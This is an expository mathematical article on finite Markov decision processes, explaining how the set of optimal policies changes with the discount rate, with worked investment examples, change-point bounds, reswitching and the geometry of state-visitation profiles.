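# How the set of optimal policies depends on the discount rate

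## Decision problems with discounted reward

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent that acts repeatedly in a world that changes partly by chance. At each step the agent sees the world's current state, picks an action and collects a reward. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Operations researchers use the model for inventory control, and engineers use it for telecommunications protocols. It is also the standard framework for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from reward. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their handbook on the subject, Feinberg and Shwartz trace the methods to work of the 1940s and 1950s. They report that many experts count Lloyd Shapley's paper on stochastic games as the first study, since a stochastic game with one player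 is a Markov decision process.

Most of these problems have no natural end, so the agent needs a way to compare endless sequences of rewards. The usual method is to multiply each reward by the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay (many authors call it the discount factor and write α or β). An agent with γ near 0 cares about little beyond the present, while one with γ near 1 weighs distant reward almost as heavily as immediate reward. For a single reward function, the best behaviour can change many times as γ moves from 0 to 1. But the set of behaviours that are best for at least one reward function is the same at every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

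### States, actions, rewards and policies

A finite Markov decision process has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions in each state, transition probabilities p(s′|s,a) for reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function. The textbook chapter *Markov Decision Problems* has a convenient small example. A country's technological level is High, Medium or Low, which yields 10, 6 or 2 billion dollars a year. Each year the government makes a heavy, moderate or light investment in technology (2, 1 or 0.5 billion), and the investment shifts the odds for next year's level:

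| Level now | Heavy investment | Moderate investment | Light investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | stays High | High 1/2, Medium 1/2 | High 1/4, Medium 3/4 |
| Medium | High 3/5, Medium 2/5 | stays Medium | Medium 2/5, Low 3/5 |
| Low | Medium 3/5, Low 2/5 | Medium 2/5, Low 3/5 | stays Low |

The yearly yield depends only on the level, so it is a reward on states, R(s). Net income, which is the yield minus the investment, also depends on the action, so it is a reward on state–action pairs, r(s,a). For example, a country at High nets 8 billion under heavy investment and 9.5 billion under light investment. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) attach reward to states in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, while Feinberg and He (2026) attach it to state–action pairs in *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*.

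Reward on state-action pairs can make any behaviour optimal, by assigning 1 to the desired action in each state and 0 to every other action. Reward on states is less flexible, because an action affects reward only through the states it leads to. From here on, rewards attach to states unless the text says otherwise.

A policy assigns one action to each state and stays fixed over time. The number of policies is the product of the number of actions in each state, here 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. An agent could also randomise or let its choice depend on the whole past, but with discounted reward it gains nothing by doing so, as the Bellman equation below shows.

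### The value of a policy

Once the agent has settled on a policy π, the world runs as a Markov chain. Its matrix P has one row per state, and the row for s lists the probabilities of each next state. The value of π from s is the expected discounted sum of reward:

V(s) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …], starting from s₀ = s.

For γ below 1 this sum is finite, because the weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ). At γ = 1 it may diverge, and Feinberg and Shwartz turn there to reward per step instead. Writing values and rewards as vectors with one entry per state gives

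V = R + γPR + γ²P²R + … = R + γPV,

so (I − γP)V = R, and therefore V = (I − γP)⁻¹R. The inverse exists for every γ below 1. If reward attaches to pairs, the vector with entries r(s,π(s)) takes the place of R.

Take the country with moderate investment at every level, net income as the reward and γ = 0.8:

V(Medium) = 5 + 0.8·V(Medium), so V(Medium) = 25.
V(High) = 9 + 0.8·(½·V(High) + ½·25), so V(High) = 19/0.6 ≈ 31.7.

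### The Bellman equation

Comparing all policies one by one soon becomes hopeless, since their number grows exponentially with the number of states. The Bellman equation characterises the best attainable value V* directly:

V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V*(s′) ].

The best value of a state is the reward for the best action now plus γ times the expected best value of the next state. The lecture notes *Infinite horizon MDPs* prove in three steps that a single policy attains V* from every state, though they minimise costs rather than maximise rewards.

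Substituting any guess for V* into the right-hand side of the equation gives a new guess. Applying this step to two different guesses shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its former size. Repeating the step therefore drives every guess to the same limit, which is the equation's only solution. Starting from zero, T repetitions give the best total discounted reward obtainable in T steps by any strategy, including those that use randomisation or memory. Rewards after step T can add or subtract at most γᵀM/(1−γ), where M is the largest absolute reward, and this bound vanishes as T grows. So no strategy beats V*. A policy that chooses an action attaining the maximum in each state has a value V that satisfies V = r + γPV, where r and P are the policy's rewards and transition matrix. V* satisfies the same equation, which has only one solution, so the policy's value equals V* in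 every state. The same policy is therefore optimal from every starting state.

In the country at γ = 0.8, heavy investment at every level passes the test. Its values are 40 from High, about 34.1 from Medium and 24.1 from Low, compared with 31.7, 25 and 17.3 for moderate investment at every level. The margin is smallest at Low, where one year of moderate investment followed by heavy investment forever would yield 23.5.

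With reward on states, R(s) comes out of the maximum because the action cannot alter it:

V*(s) = R(s) + γ · max over a of Σ p(s′|s,a) V*(s′).

For γ > 0, a policy is therefore optimal exactly when it is greedy for V*, meaning that in every state it takes an action with the highest expected V* at the next state. The factor γ in front of the maximum scales these expected values equally and does not change their order, so γ affects the choice of action only through V*.

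### What γ can stand for

Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi's *What is your discount factor?* lists half a dozen interpretations of γ from the literature and adds that practitioners have no agreed way of choosing its value. Three of these interpretations are the most important.

The oldest reason for discounting is time preference. Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, credit the constant rate to Paul Samuelson's 1937 theory of discounted utility and illustrate it with a choice between a reward of 100 at step 3 and a reward of 110 at step 4. An agent with γ = 0.75 takes the 100, while one with γ = 0.95 waits for the 110. The preference switches at γ = 10/11 ≈ 0.909, where 110γ = 100. Bringing both rewards a step closer scales their values equally, so the agent never reverses its choice as the dates approach. Robert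 Strotz showed in 1955 that only a constant rate has this property. People often do reverse their choices. In laboratory work that Gan and colleagues cite, they prefer $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years, yet prefer $20 now to $50 in three weeks. Pitis, in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, derives a form of discounting from axioms of rational choice and points out that nobody has established a fixed γ as a general model of human preferences.

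The same preference can be expressed as an interest rate ρ. If 1 dollar now is worth the same to the agent as 1 + ρ dollars one step later, then γ = 1/(1+ρ), or ρ = (1−γ)/γ. In the example, waiting one step earns 10 percent, and the agent waits when its ρ is lower than that. A γ of 0.95 corresponds to a ρ of about 5 percent, and a γ of 0.75 to about 33 percent.

The remaining interpretation treats γ as a probability of survival and involves no impatience. *Infinite horizon MDPs* describes a machine that earns $1 a day and breaks down at the end of each day with probability p. Its expected earnings are 1−p tomorrow and (1−p)² the day after, which is discounting with γ = 1−p. More generally, an agent that values all dates equally but survives each step with probability γ ranks policies exactly as a discounting agent does. Its expected lifetime is 1/(1−γ) steps, which is 5 steps at γ = 0.8 and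 100 at γ = 0.99. The transition probabilities can include this risk if we add a dead state with reward 0 and multiply every other probability by γ. The values stay the same because γ and P appear in the formula for V only as the product γP. Lowering γ therefore has the same effect on values as raising the probability of death equally in every state and under every action.

### Optimal policy sets and state-visitation profiles

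Π*(R,γ) denotes the set of all policies that are optimal from every state for reward R at discount rate γ. This set always has at least one member. Feinberg and He note that it consists of all policies that take some optimal action in each state, so if several actions tie for best in some states, the agent can combine them freely. For the country's net income, the only member is light investment everywhere at γ = 0.1 and heavy investment everywhere at γ = 0.8.

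To see what R and γ each contribute, it helps to split the value in two. The state-visitation profile of a policy from a given start is the discounted expected number of visits to each state (other names are visit distribution and occupancy measure). A visit at step t counts γᵗ. Under moderate investment, with γ = 0.8 and a start at High, the profile is 5/3 for High, 10/3 for Medium and 0 for Low. The entries add up to 5, and in general they add up to 1/(1−γ), whatever the policy. The profile from s is the row for s in the matrix (I − γP)⁻¹, so

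V(s) = Σ (visits to s′) × R(s′),

the profile multiplied by the reward vector. With the gross yields as reward, the country's value from High is 5/3·10 + 10/3·6 + 0·2 ≈ 36.7. Take off an investment of 1 billion a year, which comes to 5 after discounting, and the result is the 31.7 from before.

The profile now accounts for the environment and the discount rate, so R represents only the agent's goal. From a fixed starting state, an optimal agent chooses from a finite list of profiles one whose dot product with R is largest. Turner and colleagues prove that a policy belongs to Π*(R,γ) exactly when its profile maximizes this product from every starting state. Several policies can share a profile. The country's 27 policies have only 11 distinct profiles from High at γ = 0.8, because plans for levels the country never reaches don't affect the visits.

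### Three questions about the discount rate

The question "Does optimal behaviour depend on γ?" is ambiguous, as a variant of the choice between 100 and 110 shows. Suppose the agent can either take 100 now or wait one step and receive 110 with probability q and nothing otherwise. Waiting is better when 110·q·γ > 100.

With the reward and the environment fixed and q = 1, the optimal choice changes at γ = 10/11. In larger problems it may change many times, but Feinberg and He record as well known that Π*(R,γ) is constant on each of finitely many intervals of γ. The policies that are optimal for γ above the last change are the Blackwell-optimal policies, which are optimal for every γ sufficiently close to 1. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes environments in which, for every reward function, the set of optimal policies is the same for all γ strictly between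 0 and 1.

Suppose now that only the environment is fixed and the reward can be any function. At γ = 0.75, a prize of 110 is too small to wait for, but a prize of 140 is worth 105 after discounting, which is enough to justify the delay. At every γ above 0, waiting can be optimal or suboptimal, depending on the size of the prize. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Given a reward R, a rate γ and any other rate γ* strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a reward R′ with Π*(R′,γ*) = Π*(R,γ).

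If the reward is fixed and the transition probabilities vary, the set of policies that can be optimal does depend on γ. With a prize of 110 and γ = 0.95, waiting is optimal whenever q exceeds about 0.957. With γ = 0.75, even a certain prize is worth only 82.5, so waiting is not optimal for any q. Raising the prize can always compensate for a lower γ, but raising q cannot, because q is at most 1.

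When the reward can be any function, every policy is optimal for some reward. If R is the same number c in every state, every policy has value c/(1−γ), because every profile adds up to 1/(1−γ). The collection of policies optimal for some reward would then contain all policies in every environment, so its independence of γ would be trivial. To avoid this, a policy must be uniquely optimal, meaning that for some reward it is strictly better than every policy that behaves differently. Turner and colleagues build this strict inequality into their definition, whereas earlier work by Regan and Boutilier required only optimality. The stricter condition excludes some behaviour. For example, if an agent can stay in either of two states or move between them, alternating forever is never better than settling in whichever state has the higher reward. The profile for alternating is therefore dominated,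 meaning that it is uniquely optimal for no reward function.

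## How one reward function's optimal policies change with the discount rate

When the reward is the country's net income, the optimal policy changes five times on the way from light investment everywhere at γ = 0.1 to heavy investment everywhere at γ = 0.8:

| Discount rate | At High | At Medium | At Low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| below 5/26 ≈ 0.192 | light | light | light |
| 5/26 to 5/19 ≈ 0.263 | light | moderate | light |
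| 5/19 to 20/59 ≈ 0.339 | light | moderate | moderate |
| 20/59 to 5/12 ≈ 0.417 | light | heavy | moderate |
| 5/12 to 5/8 = 0.625 | heavy | heavy | moderate |
| above 5/8 | heavy | heavy | heavy |

The five borders are change points, the discount rates where Π*(R,γ) changes. Each one comes from a tie between investments at one level. At Low, for example, heavy investment costs 1 billion more than moderate investment and raises the chance of reaching Medium from 2/5 to 3/5. Heavy investment is better when γ · 1/5 · (V*(Medium) − V*(Low)) is more than 1, which happens when γ is above 5/8. At γ = 5/8, the two values are 8 billion apart.

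In this example a more patient government never invests less, but other problems are less orderly.

### Why the number of change points is finite

The value of a policy solves (I − γP)V = R. By Cramer's rule, each entry of V is a ratio of two determinants, and both are polynomials in γ because every matrix entry is at most linear in γ. The denominator, det(I − γP), is nonzero for γ in [0,1) because I − γP is invertible there. The value of a fixed policy from a fixed state is therefore a rational function of γ and varies smoothly on [0,1). The same argument applies when rewards depend on state–action pairs.

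At Medium, moderate investment forever is worth 5/(1−γ). Light investment at both Medium and Low is worth

V(Medium) = (5.5 − 4.6γ) / ((1−γ)(1−0.4γ)),

which exceeds 5/(1−γ) by (0.5 − 2.6γ) / ((1−γ)(1−0.4γ)). The denominator is positive, so only the numerator matters, and it changes sign at γ = 5/26. This is the first change point in the table.

For any two policies, the difference in value from a given state is again a ratio of polynomials. Its numerator has finitely many roots unless it is 0 everywhere, so the two values either cross finitely often or coincide at every γ. Feinberg and He (2025) show in *Properties of Turnpike Functions for Discounted Finite MDPs* that comparing transition probabilities over finitely many steps is enough to recognise policies whose values coincide from every state. If the two policies have the same expected reward at each of the first |S| steps, where |S|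 is the number of states, they have the same expected reward at every later step.

A finite problem has finitely many states and pairs of policies, so it has finitely many crossings. Between two neighbouring crossings, no policy overtakes another from any state, so Π*(R,γ) stays the same. Above the last crossing, the optimal policies are the Blackwell-optimal ones. Most crossings may have no effect on Π*(R,γ), because two suboptimal policies can switch order without either becoming optimal. The change points are the crossings that do affect Π*(R,γ).

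When reward depends only on the state, every policy is optimal at γ = 0, because only the current state's reward counts and no action can change it. The rest of this section concerns discount rates above 0.

### What happens at a change point

Suppose a policy π is optimal at every rate just below a change point γ₀. At those rates, its value minus the value of any other policy is at least 0. This difference is continuous in γ, so it is also at least 0 at γ₀, and π is optimal there. The same argument applies to policies that are optimal just above γ₀, so the policies from both sides are all optimal at γ₀.

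The set at γ₀ also differs from the sets on both sides. Suppose it equaled the set just above. The policies optimal just below γ₀ belong to the set at γ₀, so they would be optimal just above it too. They would then tie with the other policies optimal there on an interval, and two values that agree on an interval agree at every γ. The sets below, at and above γ₀ would therefore all be the same, and γ₀ would not be a change point.

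Feinberg and He call a rate regular if the optimal policy set is the same just below it, at it and just above it. All other rates are irregular, so an irregular point is a change point. It is a break point if the sets on the two sides differ, in which case they have no policy in common. It is a touching point if some policy is optimal at that rate but on neither side of it. Take an agent that chooses once between two paths, where one pays 1, 0 and 4 on successive steps, the other pays 0, 4 and 0, and both then end in a state with reward 0. The first path is ahead by

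1 − 4γ + 4γ² = (1 − 2γ)²,

which is positive except at γ = 1/2. There the second path draws level for an instant, and γ = 1/2 is a touching point. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Alexander Turner's doctoral thesis, contains a similar example with a shortcut that is optimal at every rate and a longer route that ties with it only at γ = 1/2.

Feinberg and He note that the same rate can be both a break point and a touching point, and for the country, γ = 5/12 is both. At High, going from light to moderate investment costs half a billion and adds 1/4 to the chance of staying there. Going from moderate to heavy costs a billion and adds 1/2. Both steps cost the same per unit of added probability, so all three investments tie at this rate. At High, light investment is optimal just below γ = 5/12 and heavy investment just above it, while moderate investment is optimal only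 at γ = 5/12.

The best attainable value changes continuously with γ, even where optimal behaviour changes abruptly. Feinberg and He (2026) show that when γ rises from α to β, no state's value changes by more than (β−α)/(1−β) times the largest absolute state value at α. For a rise from 0.80 to 0.81, the limit is about 5 percent of that largest value. An agent whose γ is slightly off may therefore act quite differently near a point where the optimal policy changes, yet lose little by its own standards.

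Near-ties do make planning harder, because a planner that looks a fixed number of steps ahead must look further when two policies are almost equally good. Lewis and Paul prove in *Uniform Turnpike Theorems for Finite Markov Decision Processes* that, in all but some exceptional problems, the required number of steps grows without limit as γ approaches certain rates. They also prove that this number stays bounded on a closed interval without change points, and Feinberg and He give a shorter proof of that result.

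A change point also requires the states to differ in value. Suppose that at some γ the optimal value is the same number c in every state. The Bellman equation then reduces to max over a of r(s,a) = (1−γ)c, so the best immediate reward is the same in every state. An agent can collect that reward at every step, and any other behaviour earns less at every γ. Feinberg and He conclude that such a problem has no change points.

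### A policy that returns

In the example of the two paths, let path A pay 1, 0 and 6, and let path B pay 0, 5 and 0. Counting from the first payment, their values are:

| γ | Path A: 1 + 6γ² | Path B: 5γ | Optimal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1.24 | 1.00 | A |
| 0.4 | 1.96 | 2.00 | B |
| 0.6 | 3.16 | 3.00 | A |
| 0.9 | 5.86 | 4.50 | A |

Path A is ahead by

1 − 5γ + 6γ² = (1 − 2γ)(1 − 3γ),

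which is negative only between γ = 1/3 and γ = 1/2. An impatient agent takes A for the immediate 1, and a patient agent takes A for the 6 at the end. In between, the 1 is too small and the 6 too distant, and the agent prefers the 5 in the middle. B's lead is never large. It peaks at 1/24, at γ = 5/12.

Economists met the same algebra in a dispute about capital, where they call it reswitching. According to *Whatever Happened to the Cambridge Capital Theory Controversies?*, David Champernowne and Joan Robinson noted the phenomenon in the 1950s, but its full significance became clear only with Piero Sraffa's book of 1960. The standard example comes from Samuelson (1966), in *A Summing Up*. *A Financial Analysis of Reswitching* retells it as a choice between two ways of making champagne. Technique a uses 7 units of labour two periods before the champagne is ready. Technique b uses 2 units three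 periods before and 6 units one period before. At an interest rate r per period, the costs per unit of output are

a: 7(1+r)²
b: 2(1+r)³ + 6(1+r).

Techniques a and b cost the same at r = 50% and r = 100%. Technique a is cheaper below 50% and above 100%, while b is cheaper in between. For example, at 75%, a costs about 21.44 and b about 21.22.

To compare this with the two paths, divide both costs by (1+r)³ and write γ for 1/(1+r). Technique b then costs more than technique a by

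2 − 7γ + 6γ² = (2 − 3γ)(1 − 2γ),

with roots at γ = 1/2 and γ = 2/3. The signs again run plus, minus, plus. The example was awkward for the view that a lower interest rate always favours more capital-intensive methods, because a technique that is cheapest at both low and high rates has no fixed place in such an order.

Greater patience does not in general move behaviour steadily in one direction. If an agent takes path A at γ = 0.2 and path B at γ = 0.4, we cannot infer which path it will take at γ = 0.6. For a choice between two fixed streams of payments, however, Descartes' rule of signs limits the number of switches. The streams' values cross at most as many times as the difference between their payments changes sign over time. If one stream pays less at first and never less after that, the difference changes sign only once, so an agent that becomes patient enough to choose that stream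 will not switch back as γ rises further.

With more sign changes, the policy can return many times, at rates we can pick in advance. To get crossings at g₁, …, gₖ, multiply out

(1 − γ/g₁)(1 − γ/g₂) … (1 − γ/gₖ)

and let one path pay the k + 1 coefficients in order, while the alternative pays nothing. Including the start and a final state with reward 0, this takes k + 3 states. An environment with |S| states can therefore have a reward function with |S| − 3 change points, even though the agent makes only one choice.

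### How many change points are possible

Cramer's rule also limits how many times two policies' values at a state s can cross as γ varies. Each value is a ratio of polynomials in γ, with a numerator of degree at most |S| − 1 and a denominator of degree at most |S|. The difference between the two values therefore has a numerator of degree at most 2|S| − 1. This numerator has a root at γ = 0, where both values equal R(s), and another at γ = 1, where both denominators are zero because each row of I − P sums to 0. The values therefore cross at most 2|S| − 3 times strictly between 0 and 1, unless they are equal for every γ.

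The published limits are slightly higher. Lippman's *On the set of optimal policies in discrete dynamic programming* (1968) gives the oldest one, that two profiles can trade places at most 2|S| + 1 times. Turner lowers this to 2|S| − 1 in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, and conjectures that the true maximum is |S| − 1. For deterministic environments, where taking a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state, *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives a limit of 2|S| − 2.

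To limit the changes of the whole set Π*(R,γ), Turner adds up the limits for all pairs of profiles. Let F(s) be the set of state-visitation profiles available from s. There are C(|F(s)|,2) = |F(s)|(|F(s)|−1)/2 pairs of them, and the set can change only where some pair trades places. Summed over starting states, this gives

(2|S| − 1) · Σ C(|F(s)|,2).

Using Lippman's limit for each pair makes the first factor 2|S| + 1 instead. Turner states the product as a bound on the number of distinct optimal policy sets, but the proof bounds the number of changes. In an environment where the agent has no choices, the product is 0, but there is still one optimal policy set. With N change points, there can be up to 2N + 1 distinct sets for discount rates between 0 and 1, one for each interval and one for each change point.

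The bound is very loose. The country has 11 profiles from High, 7 from Medium and 11 from Low. That makes 55 + 21 + 55 = 131 pairs, so the limit is 5 × 131 = 655 changes for any reward on its three levels. If the reward is the yearly yield, the actual number is 0, because heavy investment gives the best odds at every level and costs nothing. The number of profiles can also grow exponentially with the number of states, and the bound grows with it. Turner conjectures that the number of changes never grows faster than |S|².

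### Which environments allow a change point

For deterministic environments, Turner and colleagues give an exact criterion for whether any reward function has a change point, and the thesis repeats it. Let Ch(s) be the set of states the agent can reach from s in one step. Some reward function has an optimal action at s₀ that changes with γ if and only if there are states s₁ and s₁′ in Ch(s₀), and a state s₂′ in Ch(s₁′) but not in Ch(s₁), such that

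- s₂′ is not in Ch(s₀), or
- neither s₁ nor s₁′ is in Ch(s₁).

If s₂′ is not in Ch(s₀), the agent has to pass through another state to get there. Suppose the reward is 0.1 at s₁, 1 at s₂′ and 0 elsewhere. An impatient agent goes to s₁ for the 0.1, while a more patient one goes through s₁′ to collect the 1. Even if the rest of the environment favours s₁ as much as possible, the optimal choice switches to s₁′ by the time γ reaches about 0.115.

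In the other case, the agent may be able to go straight to s₂′, but from s₁ it cannot stay there or move to s₁′. With rewards of 1 on s₁, 0.99 on s₁′ and 0.9 on s₂′, the optimal policy changes with the discount rate. Choosing s₁′ over s₁ gives up 0.01 on the next step to collect 0.9 on the step after, which is worthwhile once γ exceeds about 0.011.

One of these conditions must hold, which can be proved by contradiction. Suppose that both fail and that, as γ rises, the optimal route changes for the first time, from one through s₁ to one through s₁′ and s₂′. The agent preferred s₁ when it cared mostly about the next reward, so R(s₁) > R(s₁′). Because both conditions fail, the agent can go straight from s₀ to s₂′, and from s₁ it can stay put or move on to s₁′. At the change point, neither of those options at s₁ can beat the new route, so in either case R(s₁) ≤ (1−γ)V(s₁′), and R(s₁′) < (1−γ)V(s₁′).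 But V(s₁′) = R(s₁′) + γV(s₂′), so V(s₂′) > V(s₁′). The agent would therefore do better going straight to s₂′, which contradicts the assumption that the new route is optimal.

No states meet the criterion if every state leads to every state in one step, since no s₂′ is then in Ch(s₁′) but outside Ch(s₁). At every γ between 0 and 1, the optimal policies go to a state with the highest reward and stay there, or move among several such states if they tie.

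It also fails if an agent at s₀ chooses once among several states that it can never leave. It compares one constant reward with another, and γ scales them equally. But a single extra step can make a change possible. Let s₀ lead to a, where the agent stays forever, or to b, which leads to c, where it also stays forever. The agent is indifferent when

R(a) = (1−γ)R(b) + γR(c).

With rewards of 1 on a, 0 on b and 2 on c, the set of optimal policies changes at γ = 1/2. Turner thinks the criterion is so easy to meet that the vast majority of deterministic environments satisfy it.

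Even if some reward functions have change points in an environment, most may not. In the example with a, b and c, a change point exists exactly when R(a) lies strictly between R(b) and R(c). If we draw the three rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, the probability of this is 1/3. This refutes the conjecture in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that almost all reward functions have change points if any does. The thesis does prove that a discount rate fixed in advance is almost never a change point, because the reward function would have to produce an exact tie at that rate.

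A reward function that is positive at one state and 0 at all others has no change point in any deterministic environment, because the shortest route to that state is optimal at every γ. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change its optimal policies, but reversing its sign can create a change point. Suppose an agent can enter a state c, where it may stay or leave for a resting state, or it can pass through a neutral state into a trap e. The reward is 1 at c and e and 0 elsewhere. Going to c and staying there is optimal at every γ. With the sign reversed, the agent receives −1 once if it passes through c. If it enters the trap, it receives −1 at every step, starting one step later, for a discounted total of −γ/(1−γ). The trap is optimal below γ = 1/2, where delaying the first loss outweighs the endless losses that follow, and passing through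 c is optimal above γ = 1/2.

If each state in a deterministic environment has a different reward and the reward function has no change point, an agent can act optimally at every discount rate by looking only one step ahead. For γ close to 0, an optimal policy always moves to the available state with the highest reward. Without a change point, this policy remains optimal up to γ = 1.

In a stochastic environment, even reward functions that have no change points in a deterministic environment can have them. Suppose one state has reward 1 and all others have reward 0. The agent can gamble, reaching the rewarding state on the next step with probability 1/2 and a dead end otherwise, or take a sure route that is one step longer. The gamble is better when γ < 1/2, and the sure route is better when γ > 1/2. Turner gives an example with the same change point and conjectures that an exact criterion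 exists for stochastic environments, but does not state one.

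## Which state-visitation profiles can be optimal

For any fixed γ between 0 and 1 and any reward function, an optimal agent starting from a given state picks an available profile with the largest dot product with the reward. Which behaviours can be optimal therefore depends on the relative positions of the available profiles. For example, a profile halfway between two others can never have a larger dot product than both. The shape of the set of profiles is easiest to work out when they record actions as well as states.

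### The flow equations

Let n(s,a) be the discounted expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, where a time at step t counts γᵗ as before. Visits to a state s′ come from two sources. The agent may start there, or it may arrive from wherever it was one step earlier, and the extra step multiplies the weight of the visit by γ. Hence, for every state s′,

Σₐ n(s′,a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) n(s,a),

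where μ(s′) is the probability of starting at s′ and the sum on the right runs over all pairs (s,a). These are the flow equations. For the country with moderate investment at every level, γ = 0.8 and a start at High, n is 5/3 for moderate investment at High and 10/3 for moderate investment at Medium. The equation for Medium holds because 0.8·(½·5/3 + 10/3) = 10/3.

Every non-negative solution to the flow equations also comes from some policy, if we allow randomisation. That policy takes action a in state s with probability n(s,a) divided by the total for s, and can do anything in states whose total is 0. The flow equations then make the totals equal the start probabilities plus γ times the arrivals under this policy. Only one set of totals has this property, because I − γP is invertible. The policy's own profile has it, so the totals must be that profile. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front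 in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the same construction for long-run average costs.

The attainable profiles therefore form a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides. The expected discounted reward is Σ r(s,a)·n(s,a), which is linear in n, so finding an optimal policy is a linear programme: maximise a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. *Singularly perturbed linear programs and Markov decision processes* (Avrachenkov, Filar and colleagues, 2016) traces this approach to papers that d'Epenoux, De Ghellinck and Manne published in 1960. Cyrus Derman's 1970 book on finite-state decision processes also covers it. Changing γ deforms the polytope but changing the reward does not, because γ appears only in the constraints and the reward only in the function to maximise.

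Avrachenkov and colleagues write the programme in its dual form, which has one variable v(s) per state: minimise Σ μ(s)v(s), subject to

v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′) for every pair (s,a).

If every state has a positive start probability, the solution is V*. The two forms together show how far any profile falls short of the optimum. Write

g(s,a) = V*(s) − r(s,a) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V*(s′)

for the loss from taking action a once in s and acting optimally afterwards. Multiplying each flow equation by V*(s′) and adding them all up gives

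optimal value − Σ r(s,a) n(s,a) = Σ g(s,a) n(s,a).

For the country's net income at γ = 0.8, a year of moderate investment at Medium loses about 1.82. A country that starts at Medium and always invests moderately spends 5 discounted years doing this, so it loses about 9.1 in total, which is the difference between the 34.1 and the 25 found earlier. A profile is optimal exactly when it puts no weight on any pair with a positive loss.

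### Corners and deterministic policies

A corner of a polytope is a point that is not a weighted average of other points in it. Every other point is a weighted average of corners, so its reward is the same weighted average of the corners' rewards and cannot exceed the largest of them. Every reward function therefore has at least one optimal corner.

The corners are exactly the profiles of deterministic policies. A policy that randomises in a state it visits does not give a corner, because its profile is a weighted average of two others. For example, suppose there are two states, x and y, and the agent can either stay or move to the other state. Let γ = 1/2 and let the agent start at x. If it flips a fair coin each time it is at x to decide whether to stay, and never leaves y, then after discounting it visits x 4/3 times and y 2/3 times. An agent that stays at x forever visits x twice, and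 one that moves to y at once and stays there visits each state once. Averaging these two profiles with weights of 1/3 and 2/3 also gives 4/3 visits to x and 2/3 to y. As with the coin, half of the visits to x end in a stay and half in a move. Any other policy that randomises in a state it visits can be split in the same way into two policies that differ only in that state, with their profiles weighted so that each action there has the same share of visits as under the original policy.

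A deterministic policy, however, always gives a corner. Suppose its profile were a weighted average of two others. No entry can be negative, so both of the others must be 0 wherever the average is 0. The policies that produce them therefore take only the deterministic policy's action in every state they visit, so their profiles are the same as its own.

If the country can start at any level, the polytope has 27 corners, one for each policy. If it starts at High, the polytope has only 11, one for each distinct profile. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) must account for policies that share a profile when counting the corners for problems with a fixed number of steps.

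All of this depends on the objective being linear in the profile. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) studies objectives that need not be linear, such as exploration or diversity of behaviour. Suppose the agent starts at x and wants its discounted visits to y to be as close as possible to 1/2. No deterministic policy achieves 1/2, but a policy that stays at x with probability 2/3 at each step and never leaves y does.

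### Dominated profiles

When reward depends on state–action pairs, a reward of 1 for a deterministic policy's actions and 0 for all others makes that policy uniquely optimal, because any policy that acts differently in some state gets less reward starting from that state.

A reward on states pays the same for every action in a state, so only the total number of visits to each state matters. Adding up over actions projects the polytope onto a smaller one, and some of the old corners may no longer be corners. In the two-state example, the profiles from x are:

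| Behaviour from x | x, stay | x, move | y, stay | y, move | Visits to (x, y) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay at x | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (2, 0) |
| Move to y and stay | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) |
| Alternate | 0 | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 | (4/3, 2/3) |

With actions included, the three profiles are the corners of a triangle. The projection flattens the triangle into a line segment from (2, 0) to (1, 1), and alternating lands between the ends, at the same point as the coin-flipper. Its value is

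4/3·R(x) + 2/3·R(y) = 1/3·[2R(x)] + 2/3·[R(x) + R(y)],

a weighted average of the other two values. Alternating is therefore optimal only when R(x) = R(y) and all three tie, which is why its profile is dominated. With reward on pairs, paying 1 for each move would make it uniquely optimal.

Only two of the four policies are uniquely optimal for some reward on states: going to x and staying there, and going to y and staying there. The policy of staying wherever one starts is never uniquely optimal, even though its profiles from x and y are both non-dominated, because that would require both R(x) > R(y) and R(y) > R(x).

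A profile is dominated exactly when it is a weighted average of the other profiles from the same start. The value of such an average can't exceed the values of all the others, whereas some linear function separates any other profile from the rest. Turner and colleagues show that a profile is non-dominated if it has more visits to some state than any other profile, since a reward of 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere makes it uniquely optimal. They also prove that whether a policy's profile is dominated does not depend on γ, for γ strictly between 0 and 1.

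From High at γ = 0.8, the country's 11 profiles all lie in a triangle with these corners:

| Investment | High | Medium | Low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy at High | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Light at High, moderate at Medium | 1.25 | 3.75 | 0 |
| Light at every level | 1.25 | 1.10 | 2.65 |

Each corner has the most visits to one level. The other eight profiles are dominated, for more than one reason. Moderate investment at High keeps the country there with probability 1/2, the same as choosing heavy investment with probability 1/3 and light investment with probability 2/3. A country that invests lightly at High and heavily at Medium moves back and forth between the two levels, so its profile lies between those for staying at High and for settling at Medium. When reward is net income, this behaviour is still uniquely optimal from High for γ between 20/59 and 5/12, because costs depend on the investment,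 not the level.

The proportion of policies that are uniquely optimal for some reward on states can be tiny. If there are ten states and an agent can go from each one to any state in one step, including the one it is in, it has 10¹⁰ policies. Only ten of them are uniquely optimal for some such reward, one for each state the agent could go straight to and stay in.

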